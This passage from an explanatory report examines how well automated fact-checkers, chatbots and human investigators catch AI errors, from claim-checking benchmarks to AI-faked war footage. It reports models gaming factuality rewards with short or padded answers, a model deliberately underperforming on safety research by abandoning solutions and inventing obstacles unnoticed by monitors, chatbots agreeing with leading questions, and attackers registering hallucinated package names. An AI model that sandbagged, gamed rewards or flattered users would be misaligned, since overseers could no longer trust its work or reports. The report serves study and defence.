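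Agreement with human labels is a poor measure of how many errors a checker misses when most claims are supported. If 90 of 100 claims are supported, a checker that accepts every claim agrees with the humans on 90% of them and catches no errors. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, therefore measured how many unsupported claims each checker accepted. The table shows their results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of about 7,000 claims with human labels. The balanced score gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims.

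| Checker | Searches per response | Unsupported claims accepted | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 61% | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42% | 72 |
| SAFE | 107 | 66% | 62 |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50% | 61 |
| FActScore | 36 | 47% | 65 |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 36% | 65 |
| EAVer | 3 | 36% | 74 |

EAVer is a small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.8. It groups claims about the same subject, searches only when it is unsure, and reuses what it finds. Without this training or any search, Qwen3-8B accepted 90% of unsupported claims. Even EAVer would accept three or four of every ten errors it examined. SAFE, which used GPT-4.1, did worse than GPT-4.1 without search, so web access alone doesn't make a checker more likely to reject errors.

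EAVer was 85% accurate on claims it had high confidence in, 80% on those it had low confidence in, and 67% on those in between. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an obscure name makes a precise search query, whereas searching for a half-familiar claim finds pages that seem to confirm it. Their example is the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so both years appear on the relevant pages. This supports checking rare details, provided that some record contains them.

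Research reports are harder to check than biographies. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 621 claims from AI-written reports in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. SAFE was right on 56% and VeriScore on 53%. Their own program, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, finds relevant papers, and asks follow-up questions about each one. It was right on 83% of claims with GPT-4.1 and 87% with GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 version cost $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut that to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76%.

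SAFE's errors on these reports mostly came from rejecting true claims. It accepted only 41% of them, because the evidence for a scientific claim is often spread across a paper and doesn't appear in search snippets. On FaStFact-Bench, the same method accepted 66% of the unsupported claims. A checker's error rates on one kind of text are therefore a poor guide to its error rates on another, and even the main type of error can change.

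Human labels for specialist claims are also uncertain. Huang and colleagues asked specialists to judge claims in reports from their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. Without AI help, the specialists were right on 61% of the hidden claims. About five in six of those claims were false, so someone who rejected them all would have scored higher. When the specialists later reviewed verdicts and evidence from a series of automated checkers, their accuracy rose to 91%.

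The benchmark's final labels came from this process, and two of the checkers were versions of DeepFact-Eval. DeepFact-Eval's score may be too high, since the specialists had already accepted some of its corrections as the right answers. It also did well on two older test sets, agreeing with 85% and 82% of their labels. Those figures rose to 95% and 93% after Huang and colleagues re-examined the disagreements, but a review limited to disagreements can only raise the score, because any label that the program and the original annotators both got wrong still counts as correct.

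### Where each step breaks

Splitting a text into separate claims can remove the context a claim needs. Zhao and colleagues give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing the film. Splitting can also lose the connection between facts. If a program divides "the dam failed because the contractor used poor concrete" into "the dam failed" and "the contractor used poor concrete", both parts may be true even if the concrete didn't cause the failure.

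The result also varies from one run to the next. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this noise by checking simple sentences whole. Their program maps which people, things and dates a sentence connects. It checks the connections separately only if they form a long chain or fall into unconnected groups, and it keeps the full sentence available throughout. They report better average results than earlier checkers across five underlying models.

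Retrieval fails when the record is accurate but incomplete. Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but the Wikipedia page of Lanny Flaherty, an actor in it, doesn't mention this. FActScore checks a biography against its subject's page, so it would mark the claim as unsupported in a biography of Flaherty. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the models changed.

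"Unsupported" therefore often means only that the program found no evidence. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. This is hard to reconcile with the EAVer test, in which VeriScore accepted half of the unsupported claims. The two tests used different texts, and the hand-labelled figures leave out claims on which the two researchers disagreed, which are probably the hardest to judge. Anyone who plans to rely on a checker should test it on a sample of the text they need to check.

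The last step, judging, depends on another language model. When Amatya and colleagues had a different model regrade short answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, up to a third of the grades changed. A more serious problem arises when the judge makes the same factual errors as the model that wrote the text, because its approval then adds little evidence that the text is correct.

In 2025, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. On one collection of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, chance alone would produce a match about a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built the models. A judge from another company is therefore less independent than it might appear.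 Retrieval helps if the judge relies on the retrieved document instead of its memory, but a judge that would rate a claim true from memory may treat an ambiguous passage as support.

### Finding errors in reasoning

Many wrong answers contain no false name or date to look up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected long solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, the invented language used in their experiment with human checkers. Experts had confirmed each solution as correct or identified its errors. The collection can therefore be used to test whether a checker recognizes a flawed solution and whether it can explain what is wrong. The second test matters because a checker that rejects a solution for the wrong reason may have been lucky.

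In an updated version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The table shows how often the best model for each kind of material found the error that the experts had marked, and how often human experts found it on the same task.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
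| US law | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments that wrongly judge whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that judge a program correctly but for a bad reason | 40% | 26% |

The bottom row matters most for detail checks. When a flawed argument reached the right conclusion, both people and models usually missed the flaw. The experts also disagreed about these cases, so some of the marked flaws may be debatable. The low human score on medical questions is a weak standard for the models to beat because it came from a single clinician, whereas several clinicians helped set the expected answers.

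Some models were much better at detecting a flaw than at explaining it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at separating sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed science solutions. o3 did so in 79% when it also had the correct solution to compare with, so even a capable model seems to benefit from a reference record.

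Another language model judged whether each explanation matched the experts', which adds some uncertainty to all of these figures. Experts or models introduced many of the flaws on purpose, and natural errors may be easier or harder to find. Current models are much stronger than o3, so they would probably score higher. The results still show that a checker's correct verdict is weak evidence that it understood the problem.

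### Chatbots as image verifiers

Some people ask a chatbot whether a picture is real and where it comes from. The WITNESS staff who made the altered photograph of Kut describe several more tests in their Reuters Institute article. They generated a video of a deserted landscape at night and labelled it as security footage from the Gaza border. ChatGPT didn't recognise it as artificial and named two real crossings, Erez and Kerem Shalom, as possible locations. They also generated a security-camera image of Times Square. ChatGPT and Gemini judged it genuine and pointed to landmarks such as the Coca-Cola billboard and the staircase above the TKTS ticket booth.

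Both landmarks exist, so they pass an existence check. But they show only that the picture resembles Times Square, and an image generator can learn that resemblance from the many photographs taken there. A better check would compare details that change, such as which advertisements were showing at the claimed time, with other footage from that evening.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the testers asked about it neutrally. When they said they had read that it showed the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and added false context. The models in Jung and Gonen's tests accepted invented things more often when a question was worded as if they existed.

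A single misleading feature can have the same effect. The testers took a photograph of a flood rescue in Spain, added a street sign in Arabic, and changed some of the clothing to military uniforms. Gemini placed the scene in Morocco after the earthquake of September 2023. That event was real and fitted the sign, but the picture showed a flood rescue. When the testers added snow and fog to a picture of the Sahara, some models suggested Mongolia.

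These are individual demonstrations, and the article gives no error rate. The testers ran some of them in October 2025, and one gave more accurate results when they repeated it later, so newer models may do better. The failures show that supporting detail in a chatbot's answer isn't independent evidence, because the chatbot can produce it to fit a conclusion it has already reached. Investigators can still use a chatbot to suggest places to look, then compare the picture with maps and dated photographs.

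### When the record is contaminated

Checking a detail against a record assumes that the error hasn't affected the record, which isn't always true for software packages. Programmers install these packages of ready-made code by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and almost anyone can register an unused name for free. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, looking it up in the registry exposes the mistake. But an attacker who notices the invented name can register it and upload malicious code. The lookup then succeeds even though the model made up the name.

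In a study first released in 2024, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models produced more than 205,000 different invented names. The rates for newer models are probably lower.

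The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. In these reruns, 43% of the invented names came back every time. This repetition makes the attack practical, because an attacker can collect likely names by asking a model for code.

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, demonstrated the risk with "huggingface-cli", a package name that models often recommended for a real tool. The tool's actual package has a different name. Lanyado registered an empty package under the invented name and reported in March 2024 that people had downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. A public project from Alibaba told its users to install it. A checker who searched for the name then would have found a registry entry and instructions from a well-known company.

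It is safer to check when somebody registered the name and who controls it. The checker could also use a copy of the registry from before the model's release, although this would wrongly flag genuine packages that are newer. Automated checkers that rely on web search have a similar problem, because if someone publishes a model's invention online, a later search may return it as evidence. A record is a reliable check only if the model's errors can't enter it before the checker uses it.

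### Training models on factuality scores

If developers use a checker's score as a reward in training, they can end up rewarding a model for exploiting the checker's weaknesses. The simplest way to do so is to write shorter answers, which could raise the model's score without it learning anything. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, 94.5% of the claims were supported in those of about 100 words, compared with 90.5% in those of about 500.

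When the researchers put a false birth date in the opening sentence and let the model continue, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before, so early errors spreading through the text didn't explain the decline in accuracy. This is some evidence against Fan and colleagues' suggestion that early mistakes carry forward, at least within a single biography. GPT-4o seems instead to have stated its most reliable facts first and less reliable ones later. A checker who samples only the opening lines will therefore overestimate the accuracy of the whole text.

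Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found a different shortcut in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They asked a model they were training who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration lawyer and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for both accuracy and detail but left out the fact most readers would have wanted, that Wildes is best known for fighting the deportation of John Lennon.

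Their remedy was a reward with three parts:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first part is close to precision. The second part rewards detail. R is 1 if another model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much the detail and R terms count. Answers in the wrong format receive −1. To make this fast enough for training, the researchers rebuilt VeriScore to check a response in under 5 seconds instead of about 2 minutes.

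They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with different versions of the reward. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

| What the reward included | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45% | 24 | 50% |
| Precision | 70% | 30 | 44% |
| Precision and detail | 75% | 38 | 37% |
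| Precision and preference | 68% | 29 | 54% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67% | 33 | 52% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67% | 44 | 46% |

Rewarding precision and detail produced the most accurate answers in the table but also the lowest win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. Including preference in the reward largely fixed this but lowered precision by a few points. However, Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results, and they used versions of VeriScore for both training and evaluation, so the model may have learned some of VeriScore's quirks.

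Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods, including this one, on the same base model and compared them under the same conditions. None clearly beat the untrained model overall. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because it gave extremely short answers, which averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. The published version of KnowRL declined most questions on a test that didn't score refusals.

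In Chen's method, answers with more true but irrelevant claims still tended to earn higher rewards, because the preference part of the reward had too little influence. Irrelevant claims also appeared in about two fifths of long answers from the untrained model and most of the other methods, so training didn't introduce them. Amatya and colleagues used only a tenth of the original training steps and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, so their comparison isn't a full test of Chen's method. It does show that the published gains are not easy to reproduce with less training.

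They recommend reporting the number of claims and refusals alongside accuracy, and counting only relevant claims. A relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for the methods that gave long answers. But in the hand-labelled sample, only 55% of the claims the filter removed were irrelevant, so the true drop is probably smaller.

Developers can also reward the reasoning that leads to an answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factual support of the reasoning steps to the reward for a correct final answer. This gives the model feedback on where it went wrong, but the model can still raise the average by inserting factually safe steps that don't help it reach the answer.

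A model can also do poor work without stating anything false. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% in matched tasks presented as research into making models more capable. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. Someone could check an invented obstacle, but an abandoned solution may leave no false detail behind. OpenAI measured the gap by comparing completion rates under the two descriptions, which a fact checker reading a single result could not have done.

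## The record from war images and videos

People who fake war footage are trying to deceive, and some know how investigators check it. Most of the documented AI fakes come from Russia's invasion of Ukraine and from the fighting between Israel, the United States and Iran in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026. Comparing a detail with a record of the place exposed some of the best-known fakes, but more often a watermark, detection software or a visible glitch did. Large newsrooms published several fakes, and many people dismissed genuine pictures as AI.

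### Faked satellite images

Early in the 2026 war, the state-linked *Tehran Times* posted two satellite images on X, saying they showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the "before" image to Google Earth, which dates it to 10 February 2025. The site was a US naval base in Bahrain, and even the vehicles stood in the same positions.

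The parked cars also showed that the "after" image was fake. According to an AFP report in Dawn, a row of them was in exactly the same position as in the old picture. The cars in a car park normally change over a year, so the image had to be an altered copy. This check required only the older picture and no knowledge of radar, and it worked because whoever made the fake had changed the buildings but not the cars.

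Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, and the New York Times published genuine satellite images of the damage. A checker who asked only whether the attack happened would therefore have found evidence that seemed to support a fake.

Another image supposedly showed that US and Israeli jets had bombed an aircraft outline painted on the ground in Iran instead of a real plane. The analyst Tal Hagin noticed that the coordinates printed on the image were gibberish. Coordinates are easy to check because real ones identify a place. AFP also found that the image contained SynthID, an invisible watermark added by Google's image generators, which would have been enough to expose it.

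During a militant attack in Niger, pictures circulated that appeared to show the main terminal of Niamey airport on fire. Images of the airport from the satellite company Vantor helped confirm that the pictures were fake.

A fake image can also match the real layout of a site. An X account posing as the Chinese company MizarVision, which doesn't post on X, shared a black-and-white image of smoke rising from Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery. DW found that the oil tanks matched Google Earth, because the forger had started from a real image. The smoke plumes revealed the forgery, since all of them had reached nearly the same stage, as copies would.

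Checks like these depend on images from satellite companies, which restricted them during the war. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that Planet Labs extended its delay for high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks. Vantor blocked images of US and allied bases. A checker could still catch copied cars by comparing a suspicious image with an old one, but couldn't tell whether the damage was real without a recent image.

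Iran's internet shutdown also left few videos from residents to compare with suspect footage. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* puts connectivity at 1% of its normal level.

### Flags over Ukrainian towns

In July 2026 Divgen, a Russian Telegram channel with more than 75,000 subscribers, announced that Russian troops had captured the town of Bilyi Kolodiaz in north-eastern Ukraine. As evidence, it posted drone footage of a soldier holding a Russian flag. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* reports that analysts matched the terrain in the footage to the edge of Bilyi Kolodiaz, so the location was right.

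A researcher known as Playfra compared a video showing a soldier and a flag with a satellite image, and found that the soldier was the wrong size, about 3 metres wide. For example, if a road is 6 metres wide on the satellite image and the soldier covers half its width in the video, the soldier is about 3 metres wide, provided that both are equally far from the camera. Later in the video, the soldier vanishes, followed by the flag. GeoConfirmed, a project that geolocates war footage, concluded that somebody had added both to real footage from a reconnaissance drone.

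DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front line, reported that Ukraine still held the whole town. About a week later, Russia's defence ministry announced the town's capture, but the Ukrainian General Staff then placed Russian forces 10 kilometres away, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026).

The Institute for the Study of War, in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), counted at least 8 suspected AI-altered videos of this kind in June 2026, 13 in July and 14 in August. The institute is an American research group that maps the war. Commercial detection software flagged at least 10 of these 35 videos with high confidence. For the others, the institute relied largely on the judgement of its analysts, who noticed, for example, oversized soldiers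 in Dolynka and a flag that melted into a roof in Mykolaipillia.

The increase may partly reflect analysts learning what to look for. It is also unclear when the practice started. GeoConfirmed called Bilyi Kolodiaz the first case, but the institute dates the first altered flag video it saw to 11 June. United24 Media's *Russia Turns to AI-Made Victory Videos as Battlefield Gains in Ukraine Stall* quotes an 11 May assessment in which the institute already described AI-generated flag videos from several parts of the front.

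The fakes continued into the autumn. Russia's defence ministry circulated a video of a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building in Dobropillia, a city that Ukrainian forces still held nearly three weeks after Vladimir Putin announced its fall. Ruslan Leviev of the Conflict Intelligence Team, an open-source investigative group, noticed that the flag suddenly seemed to be attached to its pole by the opposite edge, which he said video compression could not explain. Katola (2026) reported in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* that in November the institute cited a clip of a supposed strike in Druzhkivka as another AI-doctored video.

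Some of these fakes seem to have been aimed at Russian commanders as well as the public. A Russian pro-war channel described an officer who hid the loss of territory by sending his superiors flag videos from more and more towns. They caught him when a soldier's legs in one video didn't touch the ground. After the Bilyi Kolodiaz video, a Russian general reportedly dismissed the commander of the regiment credited with taking the town.

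### Why a true location is not enough

Geolocation could not expose the flag videos because most of each picture was real. The institute found that the locations were accurate even when analysts suspected or had confirmed AI alteration. A correct location does little to distinguish a genuine flag video from a fake made with real footage of the same town. The institute advises investigators to look closely at the soldiers and flags instead.

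The people making these videos appear to know this. Several Russian bloggers added maps or reference points to their clips, which made the locations easier to confirm. This is the problem of predictable checks described earlier.

Even genuine footage of a soldier with a flag doesn't show who controls a town. Since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers have slipped into places that Russia doesn't hold and raised flags for the camera. The institute regards this as an attempt to exploit the way analysts map the war, because an analyst who moves the front line to every geolocated flag would credit Russia with ground it had not taken. In these cases the video is unaltered and the location is right, but the conclusion that Russia controls the place is wrong.

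### Fakes that newsrooms published

Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran on 23 June 2025. Israel's foreign minister shared a six-second black-and-white video on X, apparently from a security camera, that showed an explosion destroying the prison's entrance. DW's *Fact check* (2025) reports that the New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used or referred to the video. They later removed it and added disclaimers.

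The best evidence against the video was a 2023 photograph of the gate, which showed the same missing wall tiles and the same bare shrubs in the corner as the video. The photograph was taken in winter, but pictures taken after the strike showed trees and bushes in full leaf. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, thought someone had probably given the photograph to an AI video generator. Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, instead trace the gate images to a 2021 article, but both dates are long before the strike.

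Other details were wrong. ABC News Verify pointed out that the video carried the English label "CAMERA 07", although the main language in Iran is Farsi. CBS News reported that the sign above the door was incorrect.

None of these checks required rare expertise. Anyone who knew the date could have asked why the shrubs had no leaves in June. But editors had several reasons to believe the video was real. Israel had confirmed the strike, the gate was recognisably Evin's, and a senior minister had posted the video, though none of this showed that the footage was authentic. Because the video was grainy and black-and-white, the original photograph was also harder to find with an image search.

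The timing made the video more convincing. Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, found that an account on X posted it at 12:05 Tehran time, while the strikes were still going on. The first apparently genuine video of the aftermath they could find appeared a minute later. They think this timing suggests that somebody had prepared the video in advance. The account belonged to a network of more than 50 fake profiles, and they think an Israeli government agency or a contractor working for one most likely ran it.

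A fake of a real event can still mislead people about what happened. The video showed a neat explosion at the gate, which fit Israel's description of a symbolic strike on a place of repression. Iranian authorities said the attack killed 80 people, and Alimardani and Gregory describe deaths among residents and commuters near the prison.

Editors are also more likely to accept footage that fits a story they are already working on. SBS's *'A massive reality check'* describes how one of its Persian-language journalists, Niv Sadrolodabaee, was almost fooled by a fake video of prisoners moving into Evin. Sadrolodabaee was reporting on the treatment of political prisoners at the time, and the video matched what sources had said.

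Experts have not settled whether the Tajrish clip mentioned earlier is genuine. Iranian state media circulated it on 15 June 2025 as footage of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street, in that part of Tehran. Open-source investigators matched the buildings and compared the scene with other verified footage, and one of them located two separate strikes.

Forensic specialists who worked with WITNESS saw signs of AI in the clip. Parts of the frame were oddly blurred, and the blast seemed to affect motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. BBC Verify and Farid found no conclusive evidence of fakery. The clip was a recording of a screen playing security footage and had no metadata (the hidden information that a camera saves with a file). Filming a screen can blur the picture, so the original file would be much better evidence. Both published accounts of the dispute, in the Reuters Institute article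 and by Alimardani and Gregory, come from WITNESS staff, whose network found the signs of AI.

The location, the footage and the event can each be true or false separately:

| Case | Location | Footage | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilyi Kolodiaz flag | Correct | Real, with a soldier added | Ukraine still held the town |
| Flags raised by infiltrators | Correct | Genuine | A soldier raised a flag, but Russia didn't hold the town |
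| *Tehran Times* radar | Wrong country | AI-altered | Iran did attack the base shown |
| Evin Prison gate | Correct | Probably AI-made | Israel did bomb the prison |
| Borhan Street | Correct | Disputed | Israel did bomb the street |

**Agency photographs.** In early 2026, AI images from the Iranian agency SalamPix reached newsrooms through picture agencies, which editors usually trust. Kaptur's *A Question of Trust* describes how the images passed to the French agency Abaca Press, then to three German picture services, and finally to *Der Spiegel* and other publications. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* lists other affected outlets, including *Die Zeit*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and Deutsche Welle (DW), whose fact-checkers exposed the *Tehran Times* image. DW reports that the Dutch broadcaster RTL received SalamPix pictures from the agency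 ANP and removed them after ANP warned that they were AI-generated.

In principle, each organisation in the chain should check a picture before passing it on. Suppose a French agency, a German agency and a magazine would each catch 80% of fakes if they checked independently. Fewer than 1% would then get past all three. If the German agency and the magazine trust the French agency instead of checking, 20% would get through.

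*Der Spiegel* asked Neuramancer, an image forensics company, to analyse five suspicious pictures. The company judged three likely AI-generated, including an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier and a portrait of Ali Khamenei with his son. A naval specialist might have been able to check the ship's design, but the published finding is based on the forensic analysis.

A check can also go out of date. GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide* describes an experienced fact-checker who declared an AI-generated image authentic because a hand in it had five fingers. Early image generators often drew extra fingers, so a malformed hand was good evidence of a fake, but a normal hand was always weaker evidence of a real photograph. If half of all fakes have malformed hands and real photographs almost never do, a normal hand only halves the odds that a picture is fake. Once nearly all fakes have normal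 hands, seeing one barely changes those odds.

### Real evidence dismissed as AI

On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. Some accounts run by Iranian opponents of the government immediately called the photograph AI-generated (Alimardani and Rigot, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, 2026). Investigators later confirmed that it was authentic.

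The people who dismissed the images from Minab had not compared them with anything. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), Alimardani gives "the lighting is too good" as one of their reasons, but a well-composed photograph may be the work of a good photographer.

Detail checks supported the reports from Minab. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* describes how journalists at several European broadcasters worked together to locate the school. They identified two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings from signs in Farsi, and eyewitness videos helped confirm the area.

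Some people did check a detail, but they relied on a mistaken assumption about Iran. They doubted that so many children would have been at school on a Saturday, which anyone familiar with the country would expect because Saturday is a school day there.

Grok, the chatbot built into X, misidentified a genuine picture of the destruction as an old one from Kabul and repeated the mistake for hours. Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag that Google's SynthID detector identified as AI-made. A fake like this harms the victims' case because anyone who wants to deny the strike can point to it. Researchers use the term *liar's dividend* for the way convincing fakes make real evidence easier to dismiss.

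A detail check can produce a false alarm, as it did for Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced in Gaza. He was raising money online to feed his family when people on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the lettering embroidered on his blanket was garbled. AI generators were known for garbled text, but his accusers didn't know that cheap mass-produced textiles also often carry misspelled English as decoration, which explained the lettering.

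A detail such as garbled lettering can be more common in fakes and still appear mostly in real pictures. Suppose 10% of pictures in circulation are fake, and garbled lettering appears in 10% of fakes and 2% of real pictures. Among 1,000 pictures, 10 fakes and 18 real ones would have it. Someone who rejected every picture with garbled lettering would be wrong almost two times out of three.

In both wars with Iran, people often called genuine images fake. In EDMO's *The First AI War*, the Iranian fact-checking group Factnameh says its staff expected the usual flood of old footage with new captions on the first day of the June 2025 war. Instead, they found genuine pictures that people were calling fake, including a photograph of a body in the rubble in Tehran that some claimed was from Syria. In 2026, an account on X claimed that a New York Times photograph of huge crowds in Tehran was AI-generated.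 *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) confirmed that a photojournalist had taken it.

Armies also claim that videos are AI-generated. In July 2026, Russia's defence ministry said this about a video of a Ukrainian flag being raised in Kostiantynivka, as RT's *МО* (2026) reported. Russia had an obvious reason to say so as Ukraine's enemy, and the accusation alone is not evidence that the video was fake.

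Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026), in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, describe images that fit neither label because they show real events but AI has altered how those events look. A detection tool might correctly report that AI was involved, and a viewer might then wrongly conclude that the event was invented.

Sam Dubberley, who leads open-source investigations at Human Rights Watch, told the Reuters Institute that fakes slow his team down but haven't fundamentally changed how it works. Investigators who hope to use footage in court now have to show that it wasn't generated or altered, as well as where and when it was filmed.

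### How often a detail decided the case

The reports on these wars describe the evidence against 19 AI-made or AI-altered items clearly enough to sort them. The table leaves out disputed footage and genuine pictures. When there were several clues against an item, the table uses the one that seems to have mattered most, though this is sometimes hard to judge.

| Main evidence | Items | Number |
|---|---|---|
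| A detail compared with an outside record | Bahrain radar, Niamey airport, Evin gate, USS Abraham Lincoln, Bilyi Kolodiaz flag | 5 |
| Both a detail and a watermark | Painted aircraft | 1 |
| A fault visible in the picture itself | Flags in Dobropillia, Khrystoforivka, Dolynka and Mykolaipillia; Burj Khalifa explosion; Ras Laffan smoke | 6 |
| A watermark or logo | Burning Gulf oil fields, captured soldiers (pictures), captured soldiers (video), schoolbag | 4 |
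| Detection software or forensic analysis | SalamPix pictures, flags in Pyskunivka, flags in towns Ukraine had retaken | 3 |

An outside record was therefore the main evidence in five cases, or six with the painted aircraft. That count may be too high, since the soldier in Bilyi Kolodiaz vanished on screen, which would have raised suspicion without any measurement. In the Bahrain and Evin cases, the details helped because they led to the older picture that the forger had used. If finding that original counts as a separate method, only three or four cases remain.

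Faults in the picture were slightly more common. In the Khrystoforivka video, a flag unfurled without wind and the soldier holding it disappeared, starting with his head. A video of a rocket hitting Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper had cartoonish smoke. An attentive viewer can see these faults without any record of the place, but better generators will produce fewer of them.

Watermarks settled some cases quickly. A satellite image of burning oil fields in the Gulf still had the Google Gemini logo in the corner, and so did some pictures of American soldiers supposedly captured by Iran. Annie Lab's *False* (2026) used SynthID to show that a video of captured soldiers on a beach was AI-generated. The soldiers wore Israeli flag patches, which were enough to refute one post's claim that the video showed 43 Americans, but not another post's claim that the soldiers were Israeli.

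Only one of the 19 cases relied on the design of a weapon or vehicle. Posts in March 2026 claimed that Iran had sunk the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. Tuquero compared the ship in one video with news photographs of the real carrier and found that the lines of the runways and deck areas didn't match. There were also no credible reports of a sinking, though many people would have seen one. Alimardani and Gregory mention AI images of American-made F-35 jets, supposedly shot down, that Iranian state television broadcast in 2025. They don't describe any feature of the aircraft that exposed the images as fake.

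The published record contains little evidence that specialists regularly expose AI war footage by spotting the wrong fins or the wrong number of wheels. Such cases may be rare because a forger who alters real footage keeps the real vehicles in it, and because fact-checkers have less reason to measure a ship once they have found a watermark. Weapons experts may examine such details more often than news reports suggest, especially in genuine footage, where they need to identify the weapon used.

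When old footage has a false caption, finding the original usually settles the matter. For example, Tuquero traced footage of an explosion supposedly in Iran to a 2015 chemical warehouse accident in China. A new fake has no original to find, unless its maker started from a real picture.

### The fakes that nobody caught

All of these counts include only fakes that somebody exposed, so they don't measure how many went undetected. The New York Times identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos during the first two weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. That count is consistent with about 12 undetected fakes if investigators caught 90% of the total, or about 1,000 if they caught 10%.

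Exposed fakes are also unrepresentative of fakes in general. The Institute for the Study of War says that visible faults remain common in AI-altered footage, but such faults are one of the main reasons its analysts suspect a video. If someone adds a soldier of the right size to real drone footage and the soldier doesn't vanish, analysts may well record the video as genuine. The institute expects the true total to be higher than 35, because detection software sometimes misses alterations that trained observers can see.

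Investigators could estimate how many fakes they missed by borrowing a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 40 fakes and another, working separately, finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, so it seems to catch about two thirds of fakes, which implies about 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so about 10 escaped both teams. But this assumes that all fakes are equally easy to find, so the estimate would still be 60 even if there were another 100 fakes too good for either team to notice.

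Measuring the miss rate properly requires a test with known answers. Its organisers could take real drone footage, add soldiers to some of it, and ask geolocators to judge the whole set without knowing how many clips were altered. Including genuine clips with odd features, such as garbled lettering, would also measure false alarms. The experiments on AI-made faces and landscapes worked this way, but without maps or satellite images.

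The record of false alarms has the same gap. Investigators checked the Minab photograph because the strike was world news and a foreign minister had posted it. A genuine picture of a smaller attack, posted by someone with few followers, may never be checked, so if people dismiss it as AI, their mistake may not appear in any list of false alarms.

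## The record from court filings, papers and official reports

Opposing lawyers have to reply to a brief, so they have a reason to look up its citations and can tell the judge if one is fake. As a result, court filings have become the largest public record of AI errors that somebody caught. Research papers and official reports have no opposing side with a reason to check them, and errors in them have often lasted longer.

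### Counting decisions about fake law

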